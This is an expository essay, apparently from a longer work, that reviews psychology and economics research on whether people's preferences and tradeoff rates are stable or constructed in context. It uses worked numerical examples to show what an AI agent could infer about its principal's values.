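Query theory does without a stored price, and Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, do without a stored scale of any kind. They assume that people can tell whether one amount is larger or smaller than another, and can count, but have no lasting internal measure of how good an amount is. To judge a salary, a person compares it with a handful of others. Some of these are in front of her and some come from memory. The value of the salary is its rank among them:

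r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of salaries in the sample, including the one she is judging, and R is that salary's rank, counting up from the worst. The worst salary scores 0 and the best scores 1.

Suppose the principal is considering a job that pays $90,000. She has just had dinner with old colleagues, and the salaries that come to mind are $62,000, $70,000, $78,000, $84,000 and $105,000. The offer ranks above four of these five, so its value is 4/5, or 0.8. The next morning she looks through job listings at $80,000, $98,000, $110,000, $125,000 and $140,000. The same offer now ranks above only one of the five, so its value is 0.2.

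The salaries she remembers also affect her tradeoffs. If the employer raises the offer to $100,000, the raise adds no value in the first sample, because she remembers no salary between $90,000 and $100,000. In the second sample, the offer now exceeds the $98,000 salary, so its value rises to 0.4. She would presumably give up more free time for the raise on the second occasion, although the job and her needs are the same both times.

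Stewart and colleagues use this idea to explain patterns that other theories take as given. In a sample of a year's payments into accounts at a large British bank, they found many small payments and few large ones. Doubling a payment from £500 to £1,000 therefore less than doubles the number of other payments it exceeds, which would explain why doubling a gain less than doubles its appeal. Small withdrawals were even more common, because people receive wages in large sums and spend them a little at a time. A loss therefore ranks higher among losses than a gain of the same size does among gains, which would explain why losses seem to matter more.

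The theory also predicts that the principal's judgment of the same offer will waver. Suppose a $90,000 offer is higher than 60 percent of the salaries the principal could recall, and five of them come to mind at random. On average, the offer will be higher than three of the five. But about 9 percent of the time it will be higher than one or none, and about 8 percent of the time it will be higher than all five.

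A long-horizon agent is unusually well placed to use this theory, since it may have a record of nearly every salary, rent and fare its principal has seen. It might predict her reactions well, but it would be learning which examples she remembers, and those change with each search it runs for her. A salary's rank also shows only how it compares with other salaries, not how many dollars she would trade for an hour. Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart proposed in 2018 that people keep comparing options on one attribute at a time until one option has won clearly more comparisons than the rest. In that version, a person can choose between jobs without ever having a rate at which she would trade money for time.

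It is still uncertain how much of this is true. Stewart and colleagues doubt that examples come to mind at random, and expect recent and similar ones to come up more often. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher can explain many choices by supposing that the right examples came to mind. Some field evidence supports the importance of rank. In a 2008 study of 16,000 British employees, Gordon Brown and colleagues found that satisfaction depended on where a person's wage ranked in a comparison group, as well as on how it compared with the average. If that is right, the effect of rank isn't only a distortion in how people answer questions. The principal might really be less content with $90,000 in an office where most people earn more, and an agent that ignored this would be mistaken.

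### Ratings that follow the choice

In the additive model, a person rates and weights the attributes first, and her choice follows from the total. In 2004 Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that the choice also affects the ratings and weights. They asked 80 students to rate possible job features, such as a private office or a long commute, and to say how important each kind of feature was. Later the students chose between two jobs with those features. One offered a short commute and a private office, and the other offered slightly better pay and more vacation. The researchers also randomly assigned one job to a lively part of town and the other to a dull industrial area.

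Location largely decided the choice. When the job with the private office had the good location, 92 percent of the students chose it, and when the better-paid job had the good location, 72 percent chose that one. When the students rated the original features again, they liked those of the job they had chosen more than before, and those of the other job less. Their importance weights shifted in the same direction for everything except salary. A lively neighborhood is no reason to care more about having a private office, so the emerging choice seems to have changed the ratings. Simon and colleagues call this a *coherence shift*. They explain it with a network in which features and options reinforce each other. Liking a feature strengthens the option that has it, and the stronger option makes its features look better, until one option is clearly ahead.

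People might have been justifying a choice they had already made. To test this, the researchers told another 80 students that one of the employers might soon be taken over and that they should put off deciding. Students who later chose the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings while they waited. Those who later chose the other job had not reliably shifted theirs at that stage, so this is only partial evidence that the shift comes before the decision.

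An agent trying to learn from its principal's decisions needs to know how long such shifts last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with 28 students and asked for the ratings again a week later. The ratings of the features had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings had returned within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. They had not returned that quickly among students who had accepted a long commute and a cubicle for better pay, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

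The importance weights recovered less completely than the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students initially gave an average weight of 5.7 both to the dimensions that favored the job they would choose and to those that counted against it. Just after the choice, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, a gap of 0.41. With 28 participants, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance, but it would be premature to say that the weights had fully recovered.

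People in these experiments do seem to have stored moderate likes and dislikes, which the decision temporarily exaggerated but did not reverse. An agent that asks its principal on the day she accepts a job why she took it is therefore likely to record weights that are too extreme, and would do better to ask at another time. Still, the return to baseline shows only that people give similar answers when asked the same question in the same way, not that those answers would match preferences inferred from the prices they set or the choices they make. The jobs were also imaginary, and Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the attributes are new to a person or when she keeps going back over the decision.

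Other evidence suggests that people both retrieve and construct preferences. In *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson traced what people looked at while choosing, to find out why losses count for so much. They concluded that people first register a loss directly as a loss, and that this steers their later comparisons, which then distort how they value the options' attributes.

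### A preference seen through noise

Some economists think that people have preferences all along but find it hard to work out what those preferences imply for a complicated option, which is a modern version of the first umpire's view. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants what guaranteed sum a lottery was worth to them, and then how certain they were that its real worth to them was close to that sum. The less certain participants were, the less their answers changed with the odds. Less certain participants overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones more than others did, as though they had mixed their own estimate with a middling guess.

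In simplified form, the idea is

answer = λ × own value + (1 − λ) × default

Here the default is the figure a person would give if she had no idea, and λ is between 0 and 1 and higher the surer she is. Suppose a free hour each week is worth $2,000 a year to the principal, and λ is 0.5. One question suggests a default of $4,000, so she answers $3,000. Another suggests a default of $1,000, so she answers $1,500. If the agent knows both defaults, and λ is the same for both questions, it can recover her value. The defaults differ by $3,000 and the answers by $1,500, so 1 − λ must be 0.5. Subtracting half of the $4,000 default from her $3,000 answer leaves $1,000, which is half her value, so her value is $2,000.

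In practice the agent won't know the defaults. If it is free to choose them, it can make any two answers fit this formula, including answers from someone with no underlying value. So a noise model's fit to someone's answers is no evidence that she has an underlying preference.

Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) provides a better test. Participants valued lotteries described as 100 boxes of money, where they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. They also valued "mirrors" of these lotteries, which paid the average of all the boxes for certain. If ten boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror pays exactly $2.50, and no attitude to risk could justify valuing it at anything else. Participants nonetheless misvalued the mirrors in much the same pattern as the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for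 attitudes to risk comes from mistakes people make in valuing complicated options.

The conclusion is in dispute. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that about three-quarters of the participants missed at least one comprehension question. Those who missed none mostly valued the mirrors correctly, but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries.

The broader claim that unsure people respond too little to relevant facts has more support. Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Jeffrey Yang ran more than 30 experiments on topics from saving to taxes, and in 93 percent of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to such facts. This may partly explain why people will pay only slightly more for a safety device that prevents three times as many injuries.

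If these economists are right, an agent should ask its principal how sure she is and rely less on her answers when she is unsure. But the mirror is known to be worth $2.50, so any other answer is a mistake, whereas nobody has a correct figure for how much pay the principal should give up to live near her father. If her answers to that question are unstable, she may have a definite value that she is struggling to calculate, or she may have no definite value at all, and her uncertainty looks the same in both cases.

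### When context carries information

Another defense of stable preferences is that people are often right to respond to context. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that participants in experiments often know little about the options and can learn something from how the experimenter presents them. The usual tests check whether a preference stays the same when the context changes. McKenzie and colleagues would instead check whether it changes by as much as it should, given what the context has led the person to believe.

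The wording of a description can give people information beyond its literal meaning. People are more likely to call a half-filled container "half empty" if it used to be full, and to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one did. Someone who hears about a "90 percent survival rate" can therefore reasonably guess that the treatment is better than most. Lim Leong and colleagues found in 2017 that such guesses were enough to produce framing effects, and that the effects weakened when the researchers prevented people from guessing.

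People also learn from the options they are offered. In one study by Sher and McKenzie, participants proposed salaries for two programmers. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in an invented programming language, and the other had written 70. Participants proposed a higher salary for the candidate with better grades when they saw only one candidate, and for the more experienced candidate when they saw both. Hsee had found the same kind of reversal with the music dictionaries, but Sher and McKenzie explain it differently. Participants' estimates of how much experience was typical depended on which candidates they had seen. When Sher and McKenzie gave these estimates to new participants who each judged a single candidate, the same reversal appeared. So people may have valued experience equally in both cases and differed only in how much experience they considered a lot.

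Similar reasoning accounts for much of the *attraction effect*, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, leads more people to choose A. In 1997, Drazen Prelec and colleagues asked people how good they thought each product in a set was compared with the rest of the market, and how their own tastes compared with other people's. They used the answers to predict how much an extra option ought to change people's choices. The actual effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them.

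Even intransitive choices can be sensible if people know little enough about the options. Johannes Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie invented three sound systems with made-up attributes such as "sound depth". A was better than B on two of the three attributes, B was better than C on two, and C was better than A on two. People who saw one pair at a time had no way to know whether a difference was large or trivial, so it was reasonable to choose whichever system was better on two attributes. But that rule leads them to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and about a third of participants clearly violated a standard test of transitivity. A principal comparing insurance policies two at a time could easily do the same.

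If a person's preferences change only because her beliefs do, she may have a single set of weights, which an agent could infer by tracking what she believes about the market. On this account, people use the examples they have seen as evidence, so they should respond less to them once they know what the whole market looks like. Decision by sampling also makes those examples important, but it treats a value as just a rank among whatever comes to mind, so knowing the market should matter only if it changes which examples come to mind.

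Defaults are a harder case. People are more likely to become organ donors if donation is what happens when they do nothing, and McKenzie and colleagues report that people take the default as a recommendation. But a third of the students in one of their studies weren't sure whether they wanted to be donors. An unsure student who follows the default may be taking advice about what to want. If so, her choice reflects her trust in whoever set the default more than any view about donation.

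Several effects don't fit the information account. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson found that students' Social Security numbers influenced their selling prices for a gamble, much as in the study of keyboards and wine, even though the numbers revealed nothing about the gamble. Missing information also can't easily explain the reversals in the casino. The students choosing jobs learned nothing about private offices from the neighborhood. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that inference explains everything.

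An agent can check whether missing information caused a particular reversal. Before it asks about a job with a 40-minute commute, it can show the principal how long most people in her city travel, give the figure in both minutes a day and hours a year, and say whether it is recommending the job. If her answer still depends on the wording or on which other jobs are listed, she is probably not just using those cues to infer what the job market is like.

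## Which of a person's values hold across domains and over time?

People can answer inconsistently from one question to the next and still differ from each other in lasting ways. Psychologists usually measure this constancy as *rank-order stability*, which is high when people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a group has the same rank for caution five years later, the rank order is perfectly stable. A long-horizon agent needs to know how much its principal would give up, not only that she would give up more than her neighbor.

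Suppose an agent works out what an hour is worth to three people, first from the jobs they take and then from the flights they book:

| | An hour's value, from job choices | An hour's value, from flight choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20 | $5 |
| Beth | $40 | $10 |
| Carol | $60 | $15 |

The order is the same in both columns, and their correlation is 1, but everyone's tradeoff rate is three-quarters lower for flights than for jobs. An agent that learned only from Beth's job choices would pay up to $120 extra for a flight that saved her three hours, when she would pay no more than $30.

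The rank order could still help an agent that had data on many people. The agent might find that people generally value an hour a quarter as much when choosing flights as when choosing jobs, and divide Beth's figure by four. But this works only if the ratio is about the same for everyone, and a correlation doesn't show what the ratio is.

Conversely, a low correlation is weak evidence that people's rates have changed if the people were very similar to begin with. If three people value an hour at $39, $40 and $41, and each figure wavers by a dollar or two, their order may be completely different a week later. A researcher would then find no correlation, even though an agent could safely use $40 for all three.

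### Cautious about some things and bold about others

Attitudes to risk are the best-tested case of whether preferences carry over between domains. They also involve a tradeoff. Someone who pays $60 a year to insure against losses that average $40 a year is giving up $20 a year for safety.

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked students how likely they were to take risks with money, with their health and safety, in recreation, in ethical matters and in social life. They first gave 560 undergraduates at Ohio State University 101 items, such as co-signing a car loan for a friend, driving home after three drinks, trying bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. After refining the scale in further studies, they concluded that risk taking was highly specific to the domain, and that students were not consistently cautious or consistently bold.

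There may still be something constant underneath. Weber and colleagues describe a preference for a risky activity as

preference = a × (expected benefit) + b × (perceived risk) + c

where b is the person's attitude to risk as she herself sees it. Take a climber with a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. She rates the benefit of a climbing trip at 6 and its risk at 2, so her preference for it is 4. She rates the benefit of a stock fund at 6 too, but its risk at 7, so her preference for the fund is −1. She climbs mountains and keeps her savings in the bank, and an observer might call her bold in one domain and timid in the other, although b is the same in both.

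The students' answers mostly fitted this picture. Differences between domains were associated more with differences in the benefits and risks students perceived than with differences in b. An agent could then use b from one domain in another, provided it asked how risky the principal thought each option was. But the same students rated both the risks and their own behavior. A student who loves climbing may call it safe because she loves it, which would make her b look more constant than it is.

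### Insurance and retirement savings

Economists have tested the same question with choices that cost people real money. A common example is the insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a household can lower its deductible from $500 to $250 on either its car or its home policy, for an extra $30 a year each. It has a 10 percent chance of a car claim each year and a 4 percent chance of a home claim, so the lower deductible is worth an average of $25 a year for the car and $10 for the home. No single attitude to risk can explain why a household would take the lower deductible for its home but refuse it for its car, because it would be paying the same price for the same protection where it is less likely to need it.

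*Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) rejected the hypothesis that households have one stable level of risk aversion. Many households appeared more risk-averse when choosing a home insurance deductible than a car insurance deductible. But the test assumed that households know their true chances of a claim and maximize expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A household that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe would appear more risk-averse about its home even if its attitude to risk never changed.

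A richer model can therefore make the same kind of data look more consistent. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, used one that includes expected utility alongside several alternatives. They assumed that preferences are stable and used that assumption to narrow the range of preferences that could explain each household's choices in three lines of insurance. This may be a reasonable way to estimate preferences, but it can't also serve as evidence that they are stable.

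In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) examined whether people who took more risk than their coworkers in one decision also took more in others. They did not test for complete consistency because they doubted that anyone could do so cleanly, since such a test always depends on other assumptions that are hard to check. They studied just under 13,000 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminum company. Alcoa introduced new benefits in 2004, and many employees had to make new choices. The researchers compared employees' choices of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and how they invested their retirement savings.

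The five insurance choices were clearly related. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did. Retirement investments were much more weakly related to insurance choices, although the relationship was stronger among employees who were older, had higher incomes or seemed more financially sophisticated. Some of the agreement among insurance choices might come from habit. Employees made all five during the same enrollment period each November, and someone who picked the most generous plan every time would look consistently cautious.

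Einav and colleagues also estimated that just over 30 percent of employees made choices that could fit a single level of risk aversion across all six decisions. Even this estimate allows for a shift like the one in the table of hourly values. Their model had an adjustable parameter for each kind of decision, the same for all employees, so everyone could be more cautious about health than about retirement savings without counting as inconsistent. They note that consistent rankings are compatible with a different overall level of caution in each domain.

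The size of the stakes also seems to matter. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. Households kept their places in the ranking when the stakes were similar, but not when they were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. A principal's choice of phone insurance is therefore a poor guide to how much life insurance she would want.

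### A stable self-description

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk taking, of three kinds. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing them. They described their own willingness to take risks, reported how often they did risky things such as smoking and gambling, and performed tasks such as choosing between lotteries, mostly for real money.

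The self-descriptions correlated with each other at 0.20 on average, the reports of actual risky activities at 0.18, and the behavioral tasks at only 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the tasks, the result was almost what random rankings would have produced.

They then looked for a general factor, a single score for each person that would account for what the measures have in common. They found one, but it came mainly from the self-descriptions and reported activities. It accounted for about 19 percent of all the variation, since their model explained only 31 percent and the general factor made up 61 percent of that. They also found more specific tendencies in areas such as health, investment, recreation and driving.

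Six months later, 109 of the participants did everything again. The general factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions, compared with averages of 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for behavioral tasks. Measurement error explains some of the disagreement between tasks, but not most of it. A standard correction divides the correlation between two tasks by their reliability, and dividing 0.08 by 0.46 gives only about 0.17.

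Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct a preference differently for each task, but answer questions about themselves by drawing on memories of ordinary life, which change little in six months. Reports from acquaintances are some evidence that these answers are more than a story people repeat about themselves. In a meta-analysis of the related trait of impulsivity, cited by Frey and colleagues, self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with what other people said about a person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioral tasks.

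So if a principal tells her agent that she is a cautious person, she will probably say the same next year, and people who know her may well agree. But the agent still can't tell whether she would pay $30 or $130 a year for a lower deductible, and the tasks economists designed to produce such numbers agree least with one another.

### Broad values

People may be more consistent about what they find important in life in general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognize ten basic values: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Benevolence means care for the people one is close to, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature. In the original questionnaire, people rate specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to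 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers often subtract each person's average rating from her individual ratings, so that the scores show how much each value matters to her relative to the others.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Researchers have found roughly this arrangement in samples from dozens of countries. The circle describes how ratings vary across people. Someone who rates power higher than most people do tends to rate universalism lower than most. The circle doesn't show how much of one value a particular person would give up for another.

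These ratings are fairly stable in adults. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported in 2016 that rank-order stability was high. Anat Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that when people's values did change, values on opposite sides of the circle tended to move in opposite directions. People who had been through more life-changing events changed more.

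Predicting behavior from values is harder. In 2003, Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that expressed those values, according to both the people themselves and others who knew them. The relationship was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Social pressure may partly explain the weak relationships. If everyone expects you to help a colleague, you will probably help even if you don't value benevolence highly.

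A principal choosing between her career and her father would weigh the last two values. If she ranks benevolence above achievement, the agent has learned little, because most people do. When Schwartz and Bardi compared national rankings in 2001, benevolence usually came at or near the top and achievement around the middle.

Even an unusual ranking wouldn't show how much of one value she would trade for another. Suppose monthly visits to her father range from zero to four, salary, standing in for achievement, ranges from $80,000 to $100,000, and both scoring functions are straight lines, as in the earlier job example. "Benevolence above achievement" might mean weights of 0.51 and 0.49, which make one more visit a month worth (0.51 ÷ 0.49) × ($20,000 ÷ 4), or about $5,200 of yearly salary. It might also mean weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which make the visit worth $45,000. Both pairs of weights fit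 the ranking but would lead her to different jobs.

She can sincerely rank benevolence first without giving visits the larger weight. She rated benevolence in general, but the weight on visits depends on the range of visits being compared. She could still give up the fourth visit of the month for $2,000 a year, because three visits are nearly as good as four. She might also take the better-paid job to pay for her father's care. The agent has to know what she thinks each option would do for him before it can say which one her values favor.

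### Asking for the same tradeoff again

Discrete choice experiments come closer to measuring a rate. Researchers in health and environmental economics use them to find out how people weigh the attributes of a treatment or a landscape. Each participant makes a series of choices between options with different levels of several attributes, and a statistical model finds the weights that best predict the choices. A common version is

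ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

where A₁ and B₁ are the levels of the first attribute in the two options, and β₁ is the weight on one unit of that attribute. If the fitted weights are 0.2 for a free hour each week and 0.1 for $1,000 of yearly salary, the hour is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 thousand dollars a year.

Repeating the experiment with the same people therefore directly tests whether their rates last. Their weights can change even if their rates don't. Someone who answers more carelessly the second time may have weights of 0.1 and 0.05, half what they were before, but the hour is still worth $2,000. Averages can also hide changes in individuals. If half the participants raise their value of an hour from $1,000 to $3,000 and the other half lower theirs from $3,000 to $1,000, the average stays at $2,000.

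Ulf Liebe, Jürgen Meyerhoff and Volkmar Hartje gave the same people the same choices about the effect of wind farms on the German landscape twice, eleven months apart. In 2012 they judged the reliability of the answers to be moderate.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions at shorter intervals and tracked changes in individual people. They were interested in AI systems that learn moral preferences from human choices, and asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the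 researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognize these pairs.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own more usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. These figures indicate less consistency than they seem to, because the measure cannot exceed 50 percent, and someone who tossed a coin all ten times a pair appeared would score about 38 percent on average.

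People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored one patient, and wavered more when the facts were evenly divided. The evenly divided pairs are the ones that reveal a tradeoff rate. When one patient is better on almost every fact, a wide range of weights leads to the same choice, so a consistent answer is little evidence that the weights have stayed the same.

To see whether the weights themselves had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. They then checked how often two of a person's models would choose the same patient in 10,000 new pairs of patients, and corrected for agreement by chance. For example, if two models agreed on 80 percent of the pairs when chance would give 50 percent, the score would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores tended to be lower when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation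 was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median on both measures of stability. The 147 people in the more stable half on both came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, and increasingly on the one they considered most important. The 153 in the less stable half on both kept using many facts and changed how much importance they gave to each. For this group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted, even within two weeks.

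It is hard to tell how much of this was real change in people's priorities. Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so random error in a person's choices would make the model differ somewhat between sessions even if their weights were fixed. Keswani and colleagues measured shifting importance by adding up the changes from one session to the next, so the total can only grow, even if the weights fluctuate around the same values. Random error alone wouldn't explain why models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but that trend was slight.

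Real changes can also have more than one cause. The people who simplified their decisions might have been tired, or might have settled on what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from records of choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. Few participants would have had experience allocating kidneys, and the choices were hypothetical, so a principal's views about her own working hours might be steadier over two weeks. But an agent may have to rely on those views for years.

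### Simonson's pillow

In 2008 Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had shown several ways that context changes choices, argued that his field had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. He gave his immediate attraction to a pillow as an example of a preference that had lain dormant until he came across the right object. He called such preferences *inherent*, meaning stable parts of a person that exist before anyone tests them. Someone might be disposed to love a game console with a motion-sensitive controller years before one exists.

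His criticism of the experiments is easier to assess than his pillow example. He argues that researchers often chose options and procedures that would make people likely to construct preferences, and measured the effects immediately. People in an experiment also tend to rely on the comparison the experimenter provides, as they did with Hsee's music dictionaries, but their lasting tastes may matter more once they own and use the item. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, the job ratings returned to their original levels, which fits this criticism fairly well.

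Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree with Simonson but place the stable part at a more general level. In their view, people have lasting dispositions toward broad qualities such as comfort, speed and pleasure, which they call meta-attributes. Someone may always want a faster computer, but she decides how much a faster processor is worth relative to more cores when she compares particular computers. Her lasting preference is then mostly an ordering (faster is better), while how much of one feature she would trade for another depends on the options in front of her.

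They also point out that many demonstrations of construction depend on stable preferences of this ordered kind. The attraction effect, for example, can occur only if people recognize which option is worse, and losses can't weigh more than gains unless people agree which outcomes are losses.

To combine the two kinds of preference, Kivetz and colleagues discuss a model that Tversky and Simonson had proposed in 1993:

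V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the lasting value of option x, g(x, S) is the value it gains from being in the set of options S, and θ is how much that context counts. Suppose the principal gives a job near her father a lasting value of 6 and a job with better prospects a lasting value of 5. A recruiter then adds a third job that is clearly worse than the second. This gives the second job a context value of 2 and the first job none. If θ is 0.4, the second job scores 5.8 and she chooses the job near her father. If θ is 0.8, the second job scores 6.6 and she switches to it. An agent that sees only this one choice can't separate v from the effect of context, so it would have to watch her choose among different sets of options.

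Kivetz and colleagues admit an obvious difficulty with Simonson's proposal. If someone immediately likes a pillow, she may have had a dormant preference for it, or something about the shop may have made it attractive without her noticing. Researchers have no good way to rule out either explanation afterward. Kivetz and colleagues think the proposal deserves some patience on this point because it is new.

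*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a more critical reply, objects that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear and that stability isn't evidence against construction. A traveler who always works out which direct flight is cheapest will make consistent choices for years without storing a preference for any particular flight. The reply also argues that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as what they expect to enjoy. If so, an agent can't assume that a principal's satisfaction with a purchase reveals a context-free preference.

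### From groceries to exchange rates

The most stable preferences are probably those for familiar things that a person chooses repeatedly under similar conditions. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, connect stability with experience of a domain. An agent that reorders the principal's usual coffee is unlikely to make a serious mistake. But context still has some influence on such choices. Kivetz and colleagues cite two studies of supermarket purchase records that found signs of loss aversion, a stronger reaction to a change for the worse than to an equal change for the better. So the agent can predict that she will buy the same coffee at the same price, but it needs other evidence to predict what she will do if the price rises by a dollar.

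A person's broad priorities can also last for years, and they apply to unfamiliar decisions, where the agent has no past purchases to copy. They are most useful when the options differ mainly on one thing she cares about. If two jobs are alike except that one leaves her weekends free to see her father, the agent needs to know only that she wants to see him. If the other job pays more, the agent also needs to know how much pay she would give up for free weekends.

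Evidence for stable rates is better within a group of similar decisions than across different parts of life. Employees who bought more health coverage than their colleagues also tended to buy more dental and disability coverage, but the link with their retirement savings was much weaker, even though all of these decisions were about money. An agent that used its principal's choice of job to decide how much to pay for a shorter flight, or for a clinic nearer home, would be assuming much more than the studies of risk have shown. Some people may still have rates that hold across domains, since apparent inconsistency can come from mistaken beliefs or from the wrong model. But these studies give the agent no reason to assume that its principal is one of those people, and it would learn more about what she will pay for a shorter flight from a few of her past flight bookings than from another year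 of job offers.

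## Do experience and reflection uncover preferences or create them?

People's preferences seem to be steadiest for things they have chosen many times before. Practice might steady preferences by uncovering ones that people already had. A principal's inconsistent answers about jobs or medical treatments would then be beginner's errors, and her agent could wait for her to correct them. But practice might also create the preferences, in which case the answers she settles on will depend partly on the kind of practice she had.

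### Practice in markets

The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that practice reveals preferences people already have, a view he called the *discovered preference hypothesis*. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarizes the hypothesis as saying that everyone has coherent preferences, but people's decisions don't always reveal them. On this view, biases can influence people facing an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentives and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable preferences.

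The best-known evidence comes from attempts to get rid of preference reversals between safer bets and long shots. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with participants whose answers conflicted, so that these participants lost money by being inconsistent, and most became consistent after a few rounds. When James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, the usual reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices.

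Slovic notes that preference reversals had persisted under similar methods before, both when Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in an experimental market and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien used "money pumps", series of trades that took money from participants whose preferences were inconsistent.

A money pump also can't show which of a person's answers was right. Suppose she chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $10 and the long shot at $20. She will stop losing money if she cuts her price for the long shot to $9, raises her price for the safer bet to $21, or starts choosing the long shot. Any of these changes makes her answers consistent, so the experiment could succeed even if she had no earlier preference between the bets.

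John List found evidence outside the laboratory that trading experience weakens people's tendency to keep whatever they are given. In a 2003 study at a sports card show, he gave each of 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If people simply keep the item they like better, about half should swap. About 45 percent of professional dealers did so, but only 23 percent of other visitors. Among these other visitors, 47 percent of those who traded at least six items a month swapped, compared with 7 percent of the rest. List reported in 2011 that people also became readier to swap when he randomly gave them more trading experience, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because people who are less attached to their possessions are more likely to take up trading.

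The dealers still may not have discovered how much they liked the collectibles. A dealer plans to sell most of what he owns, so he can value an item at its resale price. His choices will be consistent, but the value comes from the market rather than from how much he likes the item. The principal can't value an evening at her father's house this way, because the evening has no resale price.

### What the market teaches

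In 2005, Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer distinguished two things people may learn in a repeated market. *Institutional learning* means learning how the rules work, for example that exaggerating a price gains nothing in certain auctions. *Value learning* means finding out how much one wants the item being traded. Institutional learning could well uncover an existing preference, because a bidder who understands the rules stops misstating it. Value learning is harder to classify, because someone who works in a noisy office for a week and hates it may have discovered a dislike she always had or developed a new one.

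Prices can also influence people directly. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 that people bidding on lotteries in repeated auctions moved their bids toward the previous round's price, an effect they called *shaping*. Bids that follow the market price become steadier, as Plott's hypothesis predicts, but they are weaker evidence of the bidder's own taste. In 2009, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience removed the usual preference reversals but produced new ones in the opposite direction. If people were gradually uncovering a consistent preference, they would have no reason to develop these new reversals.

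Imprecise preferences would help explain why people are open to this kind of influence. In a 2007 experiment, David Butler and Graham Loomes let people say whether they definitely or only probably preferred a bet to a sum of money. Participants were often unsure across a range of sums, and Butler and Loomes argued that this imprecision could explain much of the reversal pattern.

Suppose someone is sure that she prefers a bet to $6 and $14 to the bet, but is unsure about the amounts in between. In a market where the bet usually sells for $7, she might settle on a price of $8 after repeated trading. In a market where it usually sells for $13, she might settle on $12. Either price would be stable, so an experimenter who saw only one of the markets could easily think he had uncovered her true value. She had the range from the start, but where she settled within it depended on the market.

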